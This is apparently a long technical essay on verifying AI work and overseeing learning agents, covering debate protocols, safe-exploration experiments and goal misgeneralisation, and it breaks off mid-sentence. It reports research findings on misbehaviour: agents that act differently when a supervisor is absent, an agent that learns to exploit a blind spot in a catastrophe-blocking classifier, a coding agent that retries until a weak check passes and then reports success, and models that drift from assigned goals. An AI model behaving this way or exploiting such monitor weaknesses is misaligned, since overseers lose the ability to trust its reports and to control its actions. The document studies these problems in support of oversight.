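Complexity theory, which studies how computing time grows with problem size, gives a precise way to describe the difference between producing an answer and checking one. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a Sudoku of any given size has a solution is in NP, because the completed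 grid is such evidence. It is also one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for every Sudoku would give a fast method for every NP problem. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Similarly, a proof checker confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and this may take only seconds for a proof that took years to find.

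Checking work can be as hard as producing it when the claim is negative. A completed grid proves that a puzzle has a solution, but nobody knows an equally short kind of proof that works for every unsolvable puzzle. Agents make many negative claims. For example, before the retailer's agent shuts down the old database, it has to establish that no other program still uses the database. One forgotten billing script would refute this claim, but to confirm it, a checker would have to search all of the company's systems, which is the work the agent was supposed to have done.

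Some work has no complete check. An engineer can confirm that a migration plan includes a backup and a rollback step, but a plan can have every such feature and still be bad. A reviewer would also have to predict whether refunds will still reach the right customers in three years, and anyone who could do that reliably could probably have written the plan. A quick, exact check can still miss damage if the specification is incomplete, as the row count missed the telephone numbers that had lost their leading zeros. Proof checkers have this limit too, because a person still has to judge whether the theorem expresses what she meant. Checking also has little advantage over answering when the question is one of fact. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) points out that confirming a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it.

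A trained model may not check answers better than it produces them, even where checking is easier in theory. Complexity classes describe how the worst-case running time of the best algorithms grows with problem size, but a language model has a fixed size and uses whatever procedure it picked up in training. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that only the largest models they tried gained anything from checking their own answers to 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, although most models gained on school mathematics, where checking's theoretical advantage looks smaller. They suspect that the training data contained plenty of checked mathematics but little checked Sudoku.

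Matrix multiplication illustrates the same point. Computer scientists have had a shortcut for checking it since the 1970s, although Lu and colleagues class it as a task without one. Rūsiņš Freivalds's method tests whether AB = C by picking a random vector r of zeros and ones and comparing A(Br) with Cr. This takes far fewer steps than multiplying the matrices, and it catches a wrong C at least half the time. A model that checks the product by redoing the multiplication gets no benefit from the shortcut.

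### What a pass is worth

Suppose an agent's work is right with probability p. A check passes right work with probability t and wrong work with probability f, so f is the rate of missed errors. The work is right and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The probability that work is right, given that it passed, is therefore

P(right | pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

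Suppose a check passes 90 per cent of right attempts (t) and 40 per cent of wrong ones (f); these figures are invented. If 30 per cent of an agent's first attempts are right, then out of 1,000 attempts, 270 right ones and 280 wrong ones pass, so an attempt that passes has about a 49 per cent chance of being right. If 80 per cent are right, 720 right ones and 80 wrong ones pass, and the chance is 90 per cent. To judge how reliable a pass is, an engineer therefore also needs to know how often the agent is right.

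The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A pass multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 2.25 here. If t and f are equal, a pass doesn't change the odds. With a proof checker and a correctly stated theorem, f is close to zero, so a pass is convincing even when the agent is usually wrong.

A second check with the same two rates raises the probability that an accepted attempt is right from 49 to about 68 per cent, if its errors are independent of the first check's for both right and wrong work. In that case, 243 of the 300 right attempts and 112 of the 700 wrong ones pass both checks. If the second check makes the same mistakes as the first, the same 550 attempts pass and the probability stays at 49 per cent. The probability falls to about 46 per cent if the second check accepts the same 280 wrong attempts but rejects 10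 per cent of the right ones that passed the first, leaving 243 right and 280 wrong.

Knowing t and f for one check is not enough to tell whether running it again would help. A check may pass 40 per cent of wrong work because it has a 40 per cent chance of missing any given error. Or it may always miss one kind of error that makes up 40 per cent of the total, and always catch the rest. Running the check again helps only in the first case. There is some reason to expect the second pattern in language models, since Lu and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept a wrong answer when it resembles the one they would give.

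Getting from 30 per cent to 99 per cent with this check would take seven independent passes, which together would reject more than half of the right work.

The example with 80 per cent also assumes that a better agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as a worse agent's. Song and colleagues argue that a very accurate model's remaining errors are likely to be subtle. If f rises to 80 per cent for the better agent, work that passes the check is only about 82 per cent likely to be correct, compared with 80 per cent before the check. Training an agent to pass a particular check can also raise f, because the training rewards errors that the check misses.

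### Measuring what a check adds

Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the precision of the accepted answers, meaning the share of them that are right, minus the solver's accuracy:

gain = P(right | pass) − p.

In the example, the gain is 19 percentage points for the weaker agent and 10 for the stronger one, even though the check is more accurate on the stronger agent's work. It gives the correct verdict on 84 per cent of the stronger agent's attempts and 69 per cent of the weaker agent's. A check that passed every attempt would be 80 per cent accurate on the stronger agent's work, because 80 per cent of its attempts are correct, but it would produce no gain.

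Song and colleagues' generation-verification gap also covers checks that give scores. Take a generator G, which can produce many different answers to each question, and a verifier V. For each question, V's scores reweight the answers so that high-scoring ones become more frequent. With a pass-or-fail check, only the passing answers remain. If J is the average quality of the answers over all questions, then

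gap(G, V) = J(G reweighted by V) − J(G).

When G and V are the same model, the gap measures how much that model could gain from its own judgement. Since a generator with 99 per cent accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. If the example describes a single question, the relative gap is 27 per cent for the weaker agent and 50 per cent for the stronger one, though the stronger agent gains fewer percentage points.

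On a single question with a pass-or-fail check, verifier gain and the generation-verification gap are the same number. They can differ over a set of questions, because verifier gain pools all the accepted answers while the gap reweights the answers to each question separately. Suppose the weaker agent is right 59 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 1 per cent of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is still 30 per cent and its verifier gain is still 19 points. But 76 per cent of the accepted answers are right on each easier question and 2 per cent on each harder one. These average 39 per cent, which is 9 points above the agent's overall accuracy, so the gap is 9 points.

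The smaller figure is the relevant one for an agent that retries each task until its work passes. Lu and colleagues present verifier gain as the limit that the benefit of retrying approaches as the number of retries grows. It predicted the actual benefit well in their tests, but the two are exactly equal only in special cases, such as when all tasks are equally hard for the solver. On a task that the agent always gets wrong, a check with f = 40 per cent accepts a wrong answer after an average of 2.5 attempts. A coding agent that works until its own tests pass will eventually report success on such a task.

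### What a model can gain from its own judgement

Developers can also train a model on whichever of its own answers it rates highest. This adds no outside information, so it isn't obvious how the model could improve. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain the improvement as sharpening, which means making the model more likely to produce answers it already rates highly.

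Their theory mostly uses the simplest possible rating, the probability π(y|x) that the model gives answer y to question x. This is easy to compute for a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, but finding the most probable answer is NP-hard in the worst case. Picking the most likely word at each step can miss it. For example, if the first word is "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, this method picks "yes". But if "yes" has ten equally likely continuations and "no" has only one, each full answer beginning with "yes" has probability 0.06, while the one beginning with "no" has probability 0.4.

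Suppose a model gives the right answer to a sum with probability 0.3 and spreads the rest evenly over seventy wrong answers. The right answer is its most probable one, so perfect sharpening, which makes the model always give its most probable answer, would raise its accuracy on this question from 30 to 100 per cent. In this sense the model already had the knowledge, even though it usually answered wrongly. If one popular misconception has a probability of 0.4 instead, sharpening lowers accuracy from 30 per cent to zero, because the model then always gives the misconception. The account therefore assumes that a model's more probable answers tend to be better. Huang and colleagues take the success of earlier self-training methods as evidence that this is often true.

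A basic method samples N answers to each question, keeps the most probable one and trains the model on the results. It only works if the best answer turns up in the sample. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

C = average over questions of 1/π(y\*|x),

where y\* is the model's most probable answer. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. If y\* has a probability of 1 in 1,000, even 1,000 samples miss it 37 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid this cost, but only under further assumptions about the class of models.

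Repeating the process soon stops helping. Song and colleagues found that the generation-verification gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, while the answers became less varied.

The retailer's agent cannot learn through sharpening that the nightly backups stopped a month ago, unless that fact is already in the model. It can find out by listing the backup files, because the command's output comes from outside the model. For the same reason, running a test can be more useful than rereading the code, even when the agent wrote the test, though its choice of test still depends on its beliefs.

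### Debate between two models

If a person can't check an answer alone, a second model may be able to show them where it fails. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each model for winning.

One example is counting the prime numbers up to some huge limit, say 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it again, and so on. After about 100 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime, which is the only test the judge makes out of about 10³⁰ numbers.

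To state a general theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. Alone, this judge can settle the problems in P. If one model supplies evidence for its answer, the judge can settle those in NP. If two models can make a polynomial number of statements and both play optimally, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

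Optimal play is very hard for the debaters. In the example, an honest Bob needs the true count for half of the remaining range in every round, and the best known method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of digits. The judge must also apply the final test without error. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only". For human judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say would have to be settled by experiment for each setting.

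A lie can be much easier to tell than to refute, as in the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals and says that no interval contains a factor. Bob uses a fast test to show that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of Alice's statements is false. He would have to find a factor to identify which one, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

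*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids this problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to a faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time of order T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

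This result requires an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time, and debaters who can predict human judgement very accurately. Because people disagree, in the main version Alice states the probability that a person would accept each step. If Bob challenges a step, many people judge it, and Alice wins if the share who accept it is close enough to her figure. The final answer must also not be too sensitive to small shifts in opinion. If every probability of acceptance moves by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must move by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements is then of order K².

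That number can be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. But "constant" here means only that the number does not depend on the length of the argument. The paper does not resolve what happens if the judges are consistently wrong about some questions.

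*Debate is efficient with your time*, a later paper by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), bounds how much the judge has to read. In one example, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a circuit of s simple logic gates, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, that gate's output and its two inputs, which comes to log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a circuit of about a million gates. More generally, for any problem that efficient debate can decide, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the input's length. The debaters in this model are again all-powerful, and the judge follows fixed rules without error.

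The 2025 protocol deals with obfuscation without requiring the full argument. Alice breaks her claim into q smaller claims, and Bob only estimates the probability of each. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in the same way. If she has the direction right, she earns a reward proportional to Bob's error. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates. Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, so Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. A second round of the same kind reduces the error to 0.01, so Alice gains very little from a false claim that she can't locate herself.

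Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can hold a dishonest Alice to a low average reward with not much more computing power than she has. However, the computation he needs grows by a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims per round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. An honest Alice must be able to tell whether each smaller claim is true, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that most studies do has ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all q of its parts to be true, ρ = q.

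That makes long chains of reasoning a poor fit. Over d rounds, the theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). Repeatedly halving a million-step computation gives ρ = 2 and d = 20, so the guaranteed reward is about one two-millionth of the maximum reward for a single round. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the method takes less work than reading the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q, that is, when the argument has a lot of overlapping evidence. If the only correct argument is unstable, the protocol can't distinguish it from an obfuscated one and rejects it. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, whose definition of stability did not support the proof.

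All of these protocols need two debaters of suitable ability, at least one of whom has a reason to be honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that this is realistic and ask what a judge can do with a single untrusted model. Cryptographers have long had protocols for checking one untrusted computer, but these require a full mathematical definition of the computation, which human judgement lacks. Earlier work also showed that no single-model protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box such as human judgement. Chen and colleagues found protocols for two special cases. In the first, the black box has a simple algebraic form. In the second, the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. The judge can then check a random sample of roughly one divided by that fraction.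 If the result can survive errors in 1 per cent of the answers, a few hundred checks will probably expose a lie large enough to change it. But if losing one customer makes the retailer's migration a failure, the fraction is one in two million, and the judge needs a sample as large as the database.

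## Experiments on exploration in simulated worlds

Simulations let researchers measure how much damage a learning agent does, even when its algorithm has no proof of safety. A simulated robot can fall into the water ten thousand times without damaging a real one, and a program can count every fall. Researchers decide in advance which events count as catastrophes, let the agent learn by trial and error, and record those events along with the reward. Some experiments also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, to check whether a high reward reflects the behaviour the designers wanted.

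### Small worlds with a hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small simulated worlds. Each is a grid of at most 10 × 10 cells, where the agent moves one cell at a time and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In most of them, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step, so shorter routes earn more reward. Each world also has a hidden performance function, separate from the reward, that scores what the designers actually want.

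The researchers trained two standard algorithms for a million steps in each world. A2C adjusts the probabilities of its actions directly. Rainbow estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but all its actions are random at the start of training and 1 per cent still are at the end.

In the safe exploration task, a robot has to cross an island to its goal. It isn't waterproof, so entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step the agent receives its distance from the nearest water, and it should keep that distance above zero from the start of training. The hidden score is the same as the reward here, so safety is measured by the number of times the robot enters the water. Both algorithms learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither had any mechanism for using the distance signal.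 Training lasted a million steps, or at least 10,000 episodes, and someone who tested only the finished policies would have seen the robot cross the island well and missed these failures.

The absent-supervisor task has a hidden score that differs from the reward. A shortcut to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. A supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. The reward subtracts 30 points for stepping on the tile only when the supervisor is present, while the hidden score always subtracts them. Both algorithms learned to take the long way round under supervision and the shortcut without it. Such an agent passes every supervised test but loses slightly under 15 hidden points per episode on average, since the shortcut saves a few steps. This behavior requires no intention to deceive, because the reward had no penalty for the tile when the supervisor was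 away. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections as one remedy. If the agent couldn't tell whether anyone was watching, it would lose 15 points on average for stepping on the tile, which is enough to deter it unless the detour adds more than 15 steps.

In a third world, the shortest route involves pushing a box into a corner, where it can't be retrieved. Both algorithms took this route, which the hidden score penalises but the reward does not. Leike and colleagues expected such failures from algorithms not designed for these problems. They also dropped the worst quarter of their training runs to reduce noise, which is reasonable when comparing learning curves, but the worst runs may matter most for safety.

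### A person who blocks catastrophic actions

The obvious safeguard is to have a person stop each dangerous action before it happens. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested this on three Atari games and examined whether a program could learn to take over from the person.

Two of the researchers acted as overseer. For about four hours, one of them watched every frame of a slowed-down game while a new agent learned to play. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The computer stored each situation, the proposed action and whether the overseer had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions. They set its threshold low, so that it would err towards blocking harmless actions rather than missing catastrophes. The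 Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level, which mostly means staying away from the Coyote. An overseer can avert all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. The experiments therefore leave out a large class of accidents, those that an overseer cannot recognize in time. For example, an engineer who watches the deletion command may see nothing wrong with it if the retailer's backups stopped a month ago.

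Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalties but, after the human phase, were free to act. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe never paid. The agents went on causing them at a low rate anyway. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the protected Pong agent attempted a catastrophe that the Blocker then stopped:

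| Agent's choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random | 0.012 per episode | 0.003 per episode |
| Always its top choice | 0.079 per episode | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but switching off learning did. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, it gets no new examples of the penalty and gradually stops avoiding the zone. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. A penalised agent therefore has to repeat the catastrophe from time to time to retain what it learned, so the Blocker has to stay in place for as long as the agent learns.

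The Blocker was less successful in Road Runner. Agents in this game are known to learn to die at the right moment so that they repeat the first level, where they score more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker failed to block this, presumably because that part of the screen looked unlike its training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without oversight. Training had in effect rewarded the agent for finding errors that the Blocker missed, and this search took so long that a trial of 10 million frames would have ended before it succeeded.

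The researchers rechecked the 20,000 frames of training data, found labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight. At the lower rate, there would still be 1,600 deaths over 16 million frames.

### Why the labour does not scale

Saunders and colleagues also worked out what the overseer's time would cost elsewhere. The total is

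C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see in order to learn, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The figure was low because the new agent attempted catastrophes constantly. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe might be walking off a ledge, an agent could need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms that contain ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that this would take a year or more of human time. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years of continuous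 work.

The formula gives a worse result for the retailer. Suppose a coding agent proposes a destructive command once in 100,000 commands and a classifier needs 120 examples. An engineer who spends a minute reviewing each command would need 200,000 hours to find them, or about 100 years of full-time work.

Each way of reducing the overseer's time has a difficulty. A classifier that learns from fewer examples lowers N, if someone can build one. Agents that deliberately look for catastrophes lower ρ, and a simulator is the natural place to do this. The overseer could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but a program would then have to call her back in time, and Saunders and colleagues note that it must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The retailer faces the same problem in deciding which commands the engineer sees.

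### Safety Gym and the cost of learning

By 2019, different groups were testing their algorithms in different worlds and counting harm in different ways. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed a common standard, which OpenAI released as *Safety Gym*. Its three simulated robots are a simple point, a car and a four-legged walker. Each has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object, at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 worlds. The room is full of clutter, and running into some of it counts as harm. The program rearranges the room at the start of every episode so that an agent can't memorise a safe route.

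Ray and colleagues recommended three measures: the final policy's reward, its cost, and the average cost over all of training. Suppose two agents each train for 10 million steps, after which neither hits anything. If one hit 100,000 objects during training and the other hit 1,000, their average costs are 0.01 and 0.0001 per step, but they would look equally safe if we compared only their final policies. Many benchmark studies compare algorithms by the reward and cost of the final policy, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

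In the first results, Constrained Policy Optimization did poorly, even though it has a proof that limits how far each update can exceed the safety limit. Lagrangian methods, which adjust a penalty for harm and have no guarantee before training converges, did better. OpenAI called this surprising and said it overturned an earlier result in the field. Joshua Achiam, the lead author of that earlier work, also worked on the new experiments, so the finding did not come from a rival group. One plausible reason for the poor performance is that the proof covers an exact update, which the program only approximates.

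Ray and colleagues also objected to Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety as the ability to return, because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones. For example, it would rule out shutting down the retailer's old database, which is part of the job.

Later toolkits built on Safety Gym. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) criticized Safety Gym's standard algorithms for needing tens of millions of interactions. A physical robot that acts 60 times a second would have to run continuously for 46 hours to complete each 10 million, and it would drive worst at the start. *GUARD* (2023) combined parts of both toolkits into a platform that other researchers could extend with new algorithms and tasks.

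### How close recent methods come to zero

Standard algorithms for constrained problems can violate their constraints while they learn, as Vignola and colleagues wrote in May 2026. The newer methods that stay within their constraints do so by starting from something safe.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER, the algorithm that hands control to a conservative policy when its cost estimate gets too high. They used a demanding measure, the largest cost recorded at any point in training. In five simulated tasks, including some from Safety Gym, they trained the conservative policy in a world with slightly wrong physics and then let SOOPER continue learning in the correct one. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training in all five tasks, and its improvement in reward was comparable to or better than that of any competing method that also stayed within the limit. It also stayed within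 the limit in a further task where the agent saw only camera images. Finally, they trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to get round three tyres. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its limit and ended with roughly twice the reward of the policy it started from.

These costs are also averages. In most of the experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimated a policy's cost from a batch of 128 episodes. If the limit were 5, a batch of 127 episodes costing 4 each and one disaster costing 100 would average 4.75 and pass. The experiments avoid one weakness of the theorem by counting costs without discounting, so a late crash weighs as much as an early one. However, the program measures its uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks, and the theorem holds only if such margins of error contain the true values. The race car experiment is some evidence that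 the margins were good enough in that case.

Vignola and colleagues tested an algorithm that requires a policy to meet a safety limit in every one of a set of sampled worlds. On two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, it met the limit at every iteration in five repetitions. A version that required safety only in the average world broke the limit in both tasks. The two versions differed in how they treated uncertainty, which probably explains the result. Vignola and colleagues also ran their method on a race car, starting from recordings of earlier real drives. Here the limit applied to kinetic energy lost in collisions, so any limit above zero allows light bumps. The method again stayed within its limit, while the version that relied on an average estimate lost more energy in collisions.

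Lim and colleagues came closer to zero failures, in a much simpler world. FrozenLake is a grid of 16 cells, some of which are holes. The agent learned only from a behaviour policy that avoids the holes, and it never fell into one during training. An ordinary Q-learning agent given the same policy never fell in either, so the safety came from the policy, and whoever wrote it already knew where the holes were.

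An agent that never falls into a hole has no data to show that falling in is bad, so ordinary Q-learning overestimated the value of cells next to the holes. Lim and colleagues' algorithm avoided this by favouring actions that the behaviour policy takes. It also did well on the pole-balancing task when they supplied a hand-made controller. When the agent had to learn continuous movements from a safe dataset alone, it remained cautious but performed poorly. They acknowledge that in practice their formulation allows a small probability of visits to unsafe states.

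In simulation, an agent can therefore explore without causing harm if a person or program that already recognises the danger filters every action. The overseer did this in Pong, and the behaviour policy did it in the ice environment. Where the danger is only partly known, the methods with the best recent results keep expected harm below a set limit, but they need a safe starting policy, a sound estimate of the agent's own uncertainty and a reset after each episode.

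### Free resets and complete lists of harms

Resets are easy to overlook because a simulator performs them automatically. When the island robot breaks, the next episode begins with a working one. Vignola and colleagues point out that resets are hard to carry out in practice, and both they and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work. A race car that hits a tyre can go back to the starting line, but an agent that loses the retailer's customer records can't start again with new customers and apply what it learned.

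In simulated worlds, nothing counts as harm unless somebody has programmed a cost for it. Safety Gym varies the layout of its objects, but the kinds of harm stay fixed. A simulated data migration might assign a cost to every deleted row but none to a telephone number that loses its leading zero. An agent could then train for millions of steps at zero cost while ruining every number, and neither the average cost over training nor the cost of the final policy would show the damage.

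Ray and colleagues responded to the objection that, with constraints, people still have to state what they want, only in the cost instead of the reward. They suggested that a program could learn costs from human judgements, as others were already doing with rewards, and that costs might carry over better from one task to another. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Safety Gym can't test this conjecture while the benchmark itself supplies the costs.

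Even for the harms on the list, a count of zero is limited evidence of safety. If a fixed policy causes no catastrophe in 10,000 independent episodes, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The count is weaker evidence for an agent that is still learning, because its policy may have changed since the episodes were recorded. The Road Runner agent had a good record for 16 million frames before it found an unguarded corner of the screen, which showed that the Blocker could fail. Leike and colleagues make the general point that a set of tests can reveal a problem but can't prove that there is none.

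## Experiments on unfamiliar conditions: does the agent notice, stop or ask?

Distributional shift, which probably caused the Road Runner Blocker to fail, can make a trained system fail in three ways. The system may become less competent, as when the retailer's agent encounters an unfamiliar database program and issues commands that don't run. It may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal, such as making the row counts match, because matching counts always accompanied a good migration in its practice tasks. Or it may not notice that conditions have changed, and so neither stop nor ask for help.

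When an agent becomes less competent in unfamiliar conditions, the problem is usually visible because bad commands produce errors. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage, and its work may look successful.

### The moved coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first clear demonstration of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursues the wrong goal. The agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end.

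The agent learned to reach the coin reliably in training. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct throughout and the agent scored badly on it, so this failure differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed measure. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour the first over the second.

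Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall to find out what it was heading for. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it carried on to the right. They also examined the critic, the part of the system that predicts future reward during training. Its predictions were highest near the wall, where there was often nothing to collect, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them.

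Placing the coin randomly in only 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent go for it much more often, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A maze experiment needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the area where the cheese could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that area was quite large.

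*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the risk with two proportions. The true goal and the substitute goal require different behaviour in a share α of the levels used in training and a share β of those met in use. If an agent that follows the substitute loses a reward of C on each such level, it loses on average αC per level in training and βC in use. With C = 10, α = 0.001 and β = 0.99, the loss is 0.01 in training and 9.9 in use, so training gives the agent almost no incentive to learn the true goal.

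More varied training helps only if the designer knows what to vary. *CoinRun* (2023) reports another remedy, which is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels without any reward information. An agent trained this way generalised correctly. This approach requires access to the new conditions before the agent's mistakes become harmful.

It is also hard to predict which substitute an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, preferring colour to shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach coloured shapes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. In their mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Still, a simple ranking of the objects, fitted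 to some of an agent's choices, correctly predicted its preference in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Preferences from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

### Wrong goals in language models

Later work reproduced the effect in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions whose right answer is always option A. Every example is correct, yet the model learns to choose by position, and its behaviour also shifts on data it never trained on. Further training on unbiased questions reverses the shift, but unevenly.

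In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case. They labelled the same school science questions either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" and taught a small model to imitate two characters in equal proportion. Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on only the questions labelled A raised accuracy on those questions from 0.40 to 0.63 and lowered it on questions labelled B from 0.40 to zero.

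Their explanation treats the model as a mixture of policies with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. If policy i earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks and the whole mixture earns R, training changes the (unnormalised) log-weight of policy i at a rate of

wᵢ(rᵢ − R).

Policies that earn more reward than the mixture gain weight, and eventually only those that earn the most on the training tasks remain. The expression doesn't depend on what the policies do outside those tasks. Alice earned more than Bob on A, so the model became Alice, including her refusals on B. Barzdukas and colleagues don't claim that natural failures look like this. The experiment shows that a model's training scores can improve while its performance collapses on identical questions under another label, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

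An agent can also drift from its goal during a single long task. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift found that every agent tested drifted from its assigned goal under adversarial pressure, such as competing goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reported that most state-of-the-art models resisted such pressure in a stock-trading simulation, but those models often drifted too when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. This would matter for the retailer whenever one agent takes over a half-finished migration from another.

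### Why an agent may not notice

A detector can catch a shift by comparing each new situation with the training data and flagging those that look unusual. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 tasks, it would raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

The detector also has to distinguish the differences that matter from those that don't. Nearly every CoinRun level is new in some way, so a moved coin is just one difference among many. The retailer's stopped backups might not show in the agent's inputs at all. The detector would not flag either problem because its inputs would look ordinary.

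The other approach relies on the agent's confidence. Its calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has a standard measure, the expected calibration error. Sort the runs into groups by stated confidence and compute

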